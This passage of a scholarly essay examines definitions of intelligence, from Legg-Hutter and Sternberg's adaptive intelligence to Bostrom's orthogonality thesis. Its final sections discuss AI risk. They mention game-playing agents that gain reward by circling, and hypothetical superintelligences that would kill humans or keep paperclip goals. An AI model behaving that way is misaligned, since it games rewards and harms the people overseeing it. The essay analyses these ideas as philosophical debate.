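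Legg and Hutter object that the condition is superfluous if resources are always limited, and wrong otherwise. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

The rat example is a good argument against giving an animal extra credit for intelligence because its brain is small, but Wang's definition need not do that. It can be read as describing the conditions under which intelligence matters. An agent with unlimited time could try every possibility, so it would never have to judge which to try first.

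Wang's definition doesn't specify what the agent adapts for. A wild animal's adaptations mostly help it survive and breed, but a trading program can adapt to a fish market purely to make money for its owner. It may make the most money while the fish are running out.

### Borrowing the human ability hierarchy

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) returned to the psychologists' methods in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities and gave each one 10 per cent of the total score. They left out physical abilities. The version of the hierarchy described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch.

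They then split each broad ability into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 per cent each. Examiners can use the best questions available at the time, so no fixed list exists for developers to train on. The paper scored two of OpenAI's language models, from 2023 and 2025, as follows:

| Ability (10 per cent each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
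|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Adding the scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Developers can also disguise a gap. For instance, if a model cannot remember its last conversation, they can give it a very long text each time. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would be stricter, and would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025)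 propose other alternatives to a simple checklist.

It is also doubtful whether the human hierarchy suits machines. Legg and Hutter had already criticised an earlier plan to give AI systems the psychologists' tests, because a machine might consist only of procedures for passing those tests. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by recommending that examiners rephrase questions, and by testing many narrow abilities separately. These precautions make cheating harder, but they do not show that the ten abilities are the right ones. Psychologists derived the hierarchy from how scores vary among people, and scores might vary quite differently among machines.

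This definition includes goals only as part of a task. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning, which they describe as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. One of their sample geography questions is which continent desertification threatens most. A system gets credit for naming the right continent, regardless of how it would manage the land there.

### Proposals from 2026

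More recent definitions still disagree about whether correct results are enough for intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines it in practice as "what gets tasks done correctly". In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) instead hold that intelligence lies in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and they propose seven features of that process to compare in people and machines. On their view, two fishery managers who set the same catch limit may differ in intelligence if one revised the limit after several bad years and the other copied it from a manual.

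Like Wang's definition, the one in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) assumes limited resources. It defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use, within those limits, internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. Such structure may help a system to "preserve viable futures" or to recover from a shock. This definition is closer to stewardship than the older ones, although it seems to concern the system's own future.

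*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes survival an explicit part of Chollet's fraction:

viability-corrected skill acquisition = average viability × gain in competence ÷ (costs of data, energy, development and time)

Viability is how well the system maintains the conditions of its own existence. If full viability counts as 1, a system that is half as viable as another scores half as much when both learn the same amount with the same resources. A village that became expert at fishing and starved as a result would score low, while a company that leases one lake after another would score high because it stays in business as each lake dies. The state of a habitat affects the agent's score only as far as the agent depends on it.

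### Goals taken as given

Apart from this partial exception for survival, all these definitions concern how well an agent meets goals or performs tasks, and they take the goals or tasks as given. None of them therefore includes good judgement about a habitat as part of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The definitions alone do not establish this thesis, because a definition cannot show which agents it is possible to build.

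There is a good case for measuring intelligence without judging goals. People, animals and machines pursue different ends, and a measure that favoured some ends over others would mix ability with values. Even survival is an awkward standard. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A neutral measure also captures dangerous ability. A system that could empty every lake in a country would be highly capable, and a regulator would want its score to reflect that rather than drop because the system has bad judgement.

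These definitions are only partly neutral, because whoever picks a programming language, a set of puzzles or ten equally weighted abilities is deciding what counts as intelligence. Chollet warns that optimising for a single measure often leads to shortcuts in everything the measure leaves out, which here includes the state of the lake.

A ready-made reward also leaves out a difficult part of the problem, because someone has to decide what a well-managed lake is worth and to whom. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe has no built-in reward, and that a more accurate model would include a separate "goal system" to interpret the agent's situation. They made this system part of the environment for simplicity. They also note that an agent with complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. People and companies have some control over what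 they count as success, so it is reasonable to ask how intelligently they use it.

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out part of what some of the psychologists they drew on meant by intelligence. Alfred Binet thought that the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". The formula retains his idea of adapting to circumstances, but not the good sense to see that a task is not worth doing. Legg and Hutter's ten definitions also include Robert Sternberg's earlier notion of "successful intelligence", the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life. Sternberg has since adopted a definition that also takes into account what one wants.

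## Defining intelligence as adaptation

Sternberg's newer notion, "adaptive intelligence", is intelligence that people use to help their own and other species survive and thrive. Under this definition, a person who skilfully ruins a habitat is to that extent unintelligent. Sternberg presents the definition as a return to what psychologists originally meant by "intelligence", and he supports it with a paradox about human behaviour.

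### The paradox

In 2019 Sternberg argued that almost every definition of intelligence involves the ability to adapt to the environment, even if in other words. Gottfredson's statement uses the phrases "catching on" and "making sense" of things, and Sternberg assumes that people do this in order to adapt. Yet humans, many of them high in general intelligence (g), endanger their own species. They burn fuels that change the climate, and they cause air pollution, which Sternberg links to about 4.2 million deaths a year. They invented antibiotics and then overused them until many stopped working. Some of this damage grew while average IQ scores were rising by 30 points.

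It is odd to call something an ability to adapt if people use it to wreck the conditions they live in. So either g is not intelligence, or intelligence is not adaptation. Sternberg takes the first view. His example is Krypton, Superman's home planet, whose people ignored a scientist's warning that it was about to explode. He thinks that letting themselves die en masse was the opposite of intelligent, however well they might have done on a Kryptonian intelligence test.

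Sternberg's argument treats intelligence as if people always used it. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking. They distinguish this capacity from everyday behaviour, which also depends on motivation, and cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how far people typically engage in intellectual activity. On their definition, the people of Krypton may have been highly intelligent but not used their intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai were not replying to Sternberg, but their distinction resolves much of his paradox.

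The meaning of "adaptation" also changes during the argument. A psychologist who says a child has adapted to a new school means the child has adjusted to new circumstances. Sternberg takes his definition from biology, where adaptation is the process by which natural selection fits a species to its environment. The people who cause climate change have mostly adapted well in the psychologist's sense, since they live comfortably in an economy that runs on oil. If the old definitions of intelligence meant this kind of adjustment, people can be intelligent by those definitions and still cause climate change.

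### Proposed ways out

Sternberg considers several ways to escape the paradox. The simplest is to say that g has nothing to do with biological adaptation, so a species could be intelligent enough to wipe itself out. He replies that nobody would eventually be left to decide whether this was right, and he asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. The first reply does not show that the view is false. A reasonable answer to the question is that an ability can evolve because it helped an animal's ancestors, then do harm in new conditions while remaining the same ability. A taste for sugar, for example, probably helped early humans find ripe fruit, and now it leads to tooth decay.

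Intelligence may instead help individuals to adapt, whatever happens to the species. Psychologists seem to assume this when they check intelligence tests against school grades and job ratings. Sternberg objects that nobody has clearly defined individual adaptation, and that grades and job ratings reflect what Western societies value. He and his colleagues studied Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled between villages across scores of miles of winter tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey he writes most of their teachers would die attempting.

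He also doubts that destructive behaviour benefits the individual. People who work for a polluting company may earn more, but the pollution does some harm to their own health. This applies to a worker who breathes the fumes, but much less to an oil executive, who keeps the whole salary and suffers only a minute share of the warming. Like the executive, each household in the fishing village keeps its whole gain, an extra half tonne of fish, and bears only a tenth of the loss to the stock.

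Sternberg also mentions the hypothesis that intelligent life tends to destroy itself. He rejects it because intelligence is adaptive by definition, and so could not be fatal to a species. But what happens to civilisations does not depend on how we define intelligence. Advanced science could still regularly lead them to destroy themselves, even if the ability behind it were not called intelligence.

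The remaining explanation is that something other than intelligence is at fault, such as greed, narcissism or a lack of wisdom. Sternberg concedes that this might be largely correct if "intelligence" meant g. He had already tried a version of this explanation in his theory of successful intelligence, by adding wisdom to creative, analytical and practical skills, which would lower the overall rating of people who used their abilities to do harm.

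He came to think this only partly successful, because strength in the other skills can make up for a lack of wisdom. His example is someone who devises a weapon that could destroy civilisation, makes sure it works and arranges its flawless delivery. This person is creative, analytical and practical, and could still count as quite intelligent overall. Preventing this would require making wisdom necessary for high intelligence.

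Sternberg's concession about g makes the disagreement seem largely about words. He and his opponents can agree that clever people often damage the environment, partly because of greed and short-sightedness, but they differ over whether to call such people intelligent. Keeping the causes separate is more useful to anyone trying to save a lake, because greed and ignorance in a manager need different remedies.

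### The cockroach problem

If intelligence is adaptation, cockroaches seem highly intelligent. They have existed for about 300 million years, and Sternberg thinks that they and bacteria will almost certainly outlast humans. The comparison is slightly unfair, because cockroaches are thousands of species and humans are only one, but psychologists would still not want a definition that ranks cockroaches above people.

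Sternberg responds by distinguishing narrow from broad adaptation. In narrow adaptation, an animal changes itself to fit its environment. Broad adaptation also includes changing the environment to fit oneself, which he calls shaping, and finding or creating a new environment, which he calls selecting. A household in the fishing village adapts narrowly if it learns to live on potatoes as the catch shrinks. It shapes its environment if it breeds young fish and restocks the lake, and it selects a new one if it moves to another valley. Cockroaches have a limited ability to shape and select, whereas humans are exceptionally good at both.

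This puts humans back at the top, but because of abilities that also do the damage. Draining a marsh counts as shaping an environment, and a company that empties one leased lake after another is very good at selecting environments. Sternberg agrees that humans have often shaped their surroundings in harmful ways, so he counts thought and behaviour as adaptively intelligent only if they help a species or its gene pool to survive and thrive.

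The definition now combines the power to change an environment with the effects of using that power. Sternberg does not explain how much harm would cancel out how much power, so it is unclear whether a very powerful species that does harm would rank above or below a very weak one that does none. The ranking could also change without any change in ability. If our descendants made a mistake that wiped out humanity in a thousand years, it would lower the rating of people alive today.

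Others have taken the idea of adaptation further than Sternberg does. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* cites his work in a passage about replacing IQ with adaptive behaviour as a measure of human intelligence. It also reports that the testing pioneer Alfred Binet concluded that single-celled organisms were intelligent. Gignac and Szodorai question Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited knowledge and resources. They think the capacity to adapt may be too broad a notion, because many factors can help something adapt. For instance, a thick shell helps a tortoise survive but is not a form of intelligence.

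Sternberg gives the San of southern Africa and other hunter-gatherers as an example of adaptive intelligence in people. He writes that the San have existed for over 100,000 years and live in harmony with nature because they recognise the importance of collective adaptation. Long survival alone is weak evidence of this, because the San, like the village with only hand lines, may have lacked the means to do much damage. Better evidence would come from the rules that San groups follow about what to hunt and when to stop.

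### How the tests would work

Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022) think that ranking people against one another, as IQ tests do, is not enough when the future of the planet is at stake. A company, for example, may pollute less than its competitor and still pollute a great deal. *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* proposes a criterion-referenced test, which compares each answer with a fixed standard, as a driving test does.

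In their proposal, each question should concern a major world problem identified by the United Nations or a body of similar standing. The problem should affect humanity's collective future, and any reasonably well-informed person should have heard of it. It should also have several possible solutions that differ in merit and risk.

To find suitable topics, Sternberg and colleagues took 40 global priorities from two United Nations lists and searched for their keywords on the websites of eight publications, six of them American newspapers. The five topics with the most agreement were health, children, food, water and population. Climate change was not among them, although Sternberg's argument had begun with it. The method partly measures how often journalists use a word, and newspapers mention children for many reasons unrelated to global priorities. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that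 the publications they chose were not representative of the world.

Their sample task is nevertheless about climate change. It asks people to consider several perspectives and then explain what the world most needs to do now, and why. The model answer recommends solar panels, electric cars, bicycles, better insulation, less heating and air conditioning, more recycling, not watering lawns and working from home one day a week. It adds that people should not wait for governments or companies to act. Expert judges would rate each answer for creativity, analytical strength, practicality and wisdom. A wise answer promotes a common good by balancing one's own interests with those of others and with larger interests, in the short and long term, guided by ethical values. Such answers are generally neither right nor wrong, according to the education magazine Kappan.

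The sample shows that scores depend heavily on the judges. Someone might answer that the measures in the model answer achieve little without a carbon tax, which only governments can impose. One judge could rate that analysis the best of all those submitted, while another could mark it down for leaving the work to politicians. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that experts could agree on standards in advance. Agreement would make the scores more consistent, but it would not show that the experts were right about what protects the climate.

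The problem of the weapon designer arises again with the four ratings. Suppose that judges mark each quality out of ten and add the marks. The designer might get ten each for creativity, analysis and practicality and none for wisdom, for a total of 30, while a thoughtful person with seven for each quality would get 28. Multiplying the marks would give the designer zero, and requiring a minimum mark for wisdom would fail the designer. Either rule would carry out Sternberg's idea that wisdom is necessary, but a low enough mark on the most disputable of the four ratings could then rule someone out.

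The wording of the climate question shows people what to care about. Sternberg describes a task that avoids this weakness. An entrepreneur has tested a slimming supplement on 200 people for three months. Those who took it lost 21 pounds on average, compared with one pound for those on a placebo. An investment firm is considering putting $5.5 million into the product and wants advice. Good answers cover side effects, addiction, the risk to people with weakened immune systems and what happens after three months. The question doesn't mention these dangers, so it tests whether people think of harm to others when a client is thinking about profit. A similar question could describe seven steady catches from a lake and invite advice on buying a bigger boat, to test whether people ask how many fish are left.

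Even the best question of this kind measures only what people write, not how they act, which is the subject of Sternberg's paradox. The biologist who works for the company that leases lakes could write a superb answer about sustainable fishing and then continue doing the same work. Sternberg wrote that people who were careless during the COVID-19 pandemic might have been adaptively intelligent in other settings.

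### Evidence that the tests are valid

A valid test of adaptive intelligence would predict people's treatment of a shared habitat more accurately than an IQ test alone. Sternberg and colleagues reported no new data in their 2022 proposal and stated that no fully developed test existed. In 2021, Sternberg had described building one as a project of many years with an uncertain future.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of scientific reasoning that he and his colleagues based on the theory. In *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning*, Sternberg, Moravek and colleagues (2025) asked 75 students at a selective American university to suggest hypotheses, design experiments and draw conclusions from data. The students also took two standard tests of fluid intelligence, one on number series and one on sets of letters. Scores on the scientific tasks and the standard tests formed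 two separate statistical factors. Earlier studies by the same group found a similar separation.

This suggests that the tasks measure something the standard tests miss, but the method may partly explain the separation. When the group put the scientific questions into multiple-choice form in an earlier study, the correlations with fluid intelligence rose. The students also covered a narrow range of ability, and Sternberg accepted in 2021 that the scientific tests would in all likelihood correlate with general intelligence if the range were wide enough. Sternberg and colleagues also say their sample was too small and narrow to validate the theory. Even if the tasks do measure a separate talent for designing experiments, that talent is as useful for finding a faster way to empty a lake as for studying it.

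### Natural selection and the good of the species

Sternberg's argument requires biological adaptation to mean something that preserves a species. He therefore dismisses individual adaptation as "a biologically vacuous concept" and claims that evolutionary biologists "scarcely pay attention to individuals" because they study adaptation in species and larger groups.

This claim is mistaken. Natural selection depends on differences in how many offspring individuals leave, so biologists measure those differences. On the Scottish island of Rum, for example, they have followed individual red deer for decades and recorded how many calves each one produces. The definition of adaptation that Sternberg quotes also refers to selection acting on heritable variation, which includes inherited differences between individuals.

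Some biologists once held a view closer to his. In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals restrain their own breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams explained why selection would rarely produce such restraint. If the birds in a colony limit their breeding and one is born with a tendency to breed as fast as it can, that bird leaves more chicks than its neighbours. Its chicks inherit the tendency, so restrained birds become rarer in each generation, even if the whole colony later goes hungry.

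Selection between colonies could favour restraint if greedy colonies died out and restrained ones replaced them. Williams accepted this possibility but thought the effect was usually too weak to matter, because groups die and multiply much more slowly than individuals. He also warned against mistaking a side effect for an adaptation. For example, predators catch slow deer and leave a herd of fast ones, but the deer did not evolve speed to benefit the herd. Biologists still debate how often selection between groups is important. They agree that selection can favour helping relatives, who share many of the same genes, but neither process reliably protects species.

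Selection can even drive a population extinct. Kalle Parvinen (2005), a Finnish mathematician, reviewed the theory in *Evolutionary suicide*, the name for a process in which a viable population adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist. An invented example shows how this can happen. An island has room for 1,000 animals of a kind that breeds once and dies within a year. Some of them, the watchers, spend part of their time looking out for predators, and this protects everybody's young. The others, the shirkers, use the time to feed. Each watcher produces three young and each shirker produces four, and the young inherit their parent's behaviour. If there are G watchers, the fraction of all young that survive is

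G ÷ (G + 100)

and any survivors beyond 1,000 die for lack of space.

The island starts with 990 watchers and 10 shirkers. Watchers and shirkers lose the same fraction of their young, so a shirker always leaves a third more survivors than a watcher does. The ratio of shirkers to watchers therefore grows by a third every year:

| Year | Animals | Watchers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
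| 14 | 1,000 | 638 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 239 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 29 | 927 | 21 |
| 30 | 649 | 11 |
| 31 | 262 | 3 |
| 32 | 35 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 |

The island stays full for 28 years, because even 40 watchers can save enough young to fill it. When only about 30 watchers are left, deaths exceed births for the first time. The number of watchers then falls further as the population shrinks, and the population dies out within five years. Shirkers leave more offspring than watchers for as long as any watchers remain, so they are better adapted in the biologist's sense, even though their reproductive success destroys the population.

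Not every selfish trait has this effect. In 2001 Parvinen and Mats Gyllenberg showed, for a broad class of models, that evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt collapse like the one on the island. If a population instead shrinks gradually as a harmful trait develops, the animals with the most harmful form soon have too few others to exploit, and that form stops spreading. Daniel Rankin and Andrés López-Sepulcre argued in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* (2005) that it can. Much of the case is mathematical, because once a wild population has died out, it is difficult to show that its own evolution was responsible.

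*Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer, 2003) reports experiments on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather when starving and cooperate to form hardy spores. Fiegna and Velicer mixed normal bacteria with cheats, strains that exploit this cooperation, and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. In some mixtures the cheats persisted, in others they died out while the normal bacteria survived, and in at least one the whole population went extinct.

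Sternberg acknowledges the view that adaptation preserves an individual's own genes, citing Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, but says his argument holds whether the species or the individual's gene pool is at risk. The difference matters a great deal on the island, where the shirkers' genes spread until the population collapsed. In the fishing village, a household that takes an extra half tonne may raise more children than its careful neighbour. If it also saves enough money to move away before the lake fails, its genes may continue to spread. Sternberg's claim that wrecking a shared habitat is always maladaptive therefore does not follow from biology. To defend it, he has to judge adaptation by the survival of the species, a standard that does not come from natural selection.

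### Replies from g researchers

Researchers who study g were arguing with Sternberg long before he proposed adaptive intelligence. Ree and Earles (1993) replied to him and several other critics in *g Is to Psychology What Carbon Is to Chemistry*. In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, Gottfredson (2003) argued that he had too little evidence for a general practical intelligence that is separate from g and predicts success at least as well. Her objection still applies, because practical skill is part of adaptive intelligence and Sternberg continues to make much the same claim about it.

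Another reply is that g helps people to adapt in a biological sense, since it is associated with living longer. *How Intelligence Can Be a Solution to Consequential World Problems*, a collection of papers, includes one by the Scottish psychologist Ian Deary on the contributions of intelligence to "ageing well and staying alive". In an earlier study, Lawrence Whalley and Deary (2001) traced people from Aberdeen who had taken an intelligence test at the age of 11 in 1932. A child who scored 15 points lower than another was 79 per cent as likely to be alive at 76. Wealth and schooling may explain part of this difference, and the study concerns the survival of individuals, not of the species. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Sternberg's suggestion that what the tests measure is related "only vaguely, if at all" to adaptation.

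In 2021 Sternberg answered five objections he expected critics to raise against his theory of adaptive intelligence. He accepted that g has far more research behind it, that the idea of intelligence as adaptation is old and that nobody has validated a test of adaptive intelligence. He answered the charge that the concept is vague by saying that psychologists still do not know what g is after more than a century of research. He agreed that adaptive intelligence is a collection of different things, but pointed out that an IQ score also combines several subscores.

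The comparison with IQ is weaker than it looks because the parts of an IQ test correlate with one another, but Sternberg gives no similar evidence that people who are creative and practical about world problems also tend to be wise about them. His example of the weapon designer suggests they may not be.

Sternberg is not hostile to research on g. In *Neuroscience of Intelligence or Neuroscience of g?*, Sternberg (2019) reviewed a book by Richard Haier. He called it "a stunningly good book", but used the review's title to question whether the book's subject was really intelligence.

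### Facts, values and definitions

Critics might say that preserving the species is a moral aim and has no place in a definition of intelligence. Sternberg replies that conventional tests also reflect values, because someone had to decide that continuing a number series matters more than thinking of ways to prevent a disaster. He asks what value system could justify that decision.

He is right about the choice of questions, but marking the answers is different. People with very different morals can usually agree on the next number in a series, but they may not agree on the wisest response to climate change, even if they have the same facts. Gignac and Szodorai require an intelligence test to have objective, verifiable answers, which would rule out the sample task on climate change.

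Predicting whether humans will survive is a factual matter and doesn't settle whether they should try to, which is a question of value. Sternberg and colleagues write of both a "biological imperative" to continue the species and people's responsibility to perpetuate it. Evolution can help explain why most people want children, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to have them. Few people would call a couple unintelligent for using contraception, even though the couple are acting against the evolutionary process that produced them.

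Sternberg's more recent definitions are openly moral. In his 2021 book, he defines adaptive intelligence as "the use of collective talent in service of the common good." This is clearer than an appeal to biology, but people disagree about what the common good includes. If closing a lake protects the water supply of millions but ruins a village, his theory requires balancing their interests but doesn't specify how much each counts.

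The definition also covers some species more clearly than others. Sternberg mentions species that humans depend on, such as fish and cattle, while he and his colleagues mention species that depend on humans. He also writes more broadly of helping "humans and other species" to thrive. Under the narrower wording, a village could let an obscure native trout disappear and still show no lack of adaptive intelligence, as long as the remaining fish fed people for generations, even though this would be poor judgement about the habitat.

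Under the broader wording, adaptive intelligence implies good judgement about habitats by definition, so the open question is whether people with more g tend to have more adaptive intelligence. Calling the leasing company's biologist adaptively unintelligent describes her part in emptying the lake, but it doesn't explain why her employer wants the fish more than the lake, or establish whether a cleverer employer would want something else.

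## Skill at reaching goals and the choice of goals

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether becoming more intelligent would change someone's goals. Some think that good reasoning can show people which goals are worth having. If they are right, a company that empties lakes might come to value them if it became intelligent enough. Others think that reasoning only helps people reach the goals they already have, in which case a more intelligent company would empty lakes more efficiently.

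### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which he defined as the ability to reach whatever goal we have set ourselves. He considered cleverness praiseworthy if the goal is noble and ruthless if the goal is bad. A biologist who works out how to empty a lake by the last day of a lease is clever in this sense, and so is one who works out how to restore it.

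Aristotle held that practical wisdom includes cleverness but cannot serve bad goals, because nobody can have it without being good. He thought vice gives people a false idea of what is worth aiming at. Although he wrote that virtue "makes us aim at the right mark" and that practical wisdom makes us take the right means, he also expected practically wise people to deliberate about what makes a whole life go well. Scholars still disagree about how far he thought reasoning, as opposed to good character, could settle a person's ends.

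Aristotle thought people acquire good character mainly through upbringing and practice. On this view, hiring better biologists would make a company cleverer but not wiser.

Aristotle assumed that some goals are better than others. The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that reason alone could establish this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to "the scratching of my finger". He argued that reason discovers what is true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire represents nothing, so reason cannot contradict it.

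Hume accepted that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, or when someone chooses means that will not work. A household that takes too many fish because it thinks the lake can sustain the catch has made a mistake that reasoning can correct. If it knows that the fish stock will collapse and still prefers to take the fish, it has made no mistake of this kind.

Hume thought it equally consistent with reason to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, so he was not recommending selfishness. He also believed that people naturally sympathise with one another, and that they often mistake calm, steady desires, such as kindness to children, for reason. On his account, villagers who protect the lake for their grandchildren may reason no better than their neighbours but have a stronger desire of this calm kind.

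### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about all possible minds, including artificial ones. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal." An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on orthogonal axes (at right angles to each other) and a possible agent at almost every point.

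The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to store a complicated goal or use it to make decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do not protect the lake, because wanting fish is a simple goal and does not make an agent stupid. If anything, they suggest that an agent needs some intelligence to want a healthy habitat, which is a more complicated goal than a full net.

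Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He distinguishes it from rationality, which some philosophers think also requires sensible goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but points out that such a man could still be extremely good at planning.

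If Hume was right, the thesis is easy to defend, because no belief could give an intelligent agent a new final goal without some accompanying desire. Bostrom describes several ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

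Bostrom does not prove that anyone could build such agents. His definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to accept because it leaves out judgement about goals. The thesis is still not trivial, since an agent might need certain goals to become skilled at planning.

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. Developers can choose almost any reward, as long as the system earns it often enough to learn from it, and the system can become very good at collecting it. Some programs that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended.

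Dung leaves open whether an equally wide choice of rewards could produce a system that solves many complex problems in the real world. Some rewards may be too narrow for that, but a reward for making money from fishing would not be, because earning it might require a system to understand weather, markets and people.

### What is possible and what is likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. A dog with no interest in food is possible, but a breeder would not expect to produce one. Bostrom himself notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. But he thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people)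 whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

If the thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee good judgement about a habitat, but the two may still tend to occur together. Evolution, upbringing or training shapes real agents, and these processes might produce concern for others along with intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that the ability to respond to evidence develops together with the ability to respond to ethically relevant facts. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits.

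Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals. Many leading scientists were Jewish and had reasons to oppose the Nazis that were unrelated to their intelligence. Two Nobel-winning German physicists, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were also enthusiastic supporters of the Nazis.

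### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, dispute a standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument assumes that superintelligent AI would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for "instrumental intelligence", the skill of reaching a given goal, but doubt that it holds for "general intelligence", which people have and which includes the ability to question a goal. They think that escaping human control would take general intelligence. They conclude that the argument does not work, because its two assumptions hold for different kinds of intelligence.

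Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They also imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that the program could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everybody would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. After all, people sometimes reflect on their goals and change them.

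Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a program could consider this idea without accepting it. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. If it switched because ecosystems are more valuable, Häggström argues, its goal was never simply to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along.

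Müller and Cannon's general fits this reply because she gives up a battle to win the war, which was already her goal. But people seldom have just one final goal. A fisherman may want a high income and also want his grandchildren to fish, and he can question either desire in light of the other. The more intelligent he is, the sooner he may notice that the two conflict. Reflection can therefore lead people to protect a lake if they already care about something that depends on it, but it would be less likely to lead a company that cares only about profit to do so.

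Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly. A lake could therefore still be in danger even if they are right about general intelligence.

### Moral truths

Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can keep a goal like making paperclips. That assumption might be false if there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants. Parfit, who believed in such truths, thought that future agony gives a person a reason to avoid it, even if the person does not care about it. Someone who ignores the agony of others might be failing to recognise a similar reason.

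De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that reason favours impartial concern for everyone's welfare. They start from a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to pursue the good of all, and found no way to choose between them when they conflict.

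De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to settle the matter by considering how people came to hold each view. Favouring ourselves and our relatives helped our ancestors to leave descendants, so evolution would have inclined us to do it whether or not it is justified. Equal concern for strangers would not have helped them this way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people arrived at it by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it is useful in general.

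Crisp (2025), in an article of the same title, replies that evolution would not have favoured pure self-interest either, since it also favours helping relatives. But he has become more sympathetic to their conclusion. He imagines one planet where rational beings sacrifice welfare for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish, and the first group seems less clearly rational to him. Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and impartiality* that evolution also explains why people think suffering is bad, so the argument against favouring oneself would undermine that belief too. Any way of rescuing the belief about suffering would also rescue favouring oneself.

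Crisp thinks that moral philosophers are as far from agreement as they were a century ago. If reasoning reliably led to moral truths, experts might have come closer to agreeing by now. But their disagreement doesn't prove that reasoning is unreliable here, because better reasoners than humans might agree.

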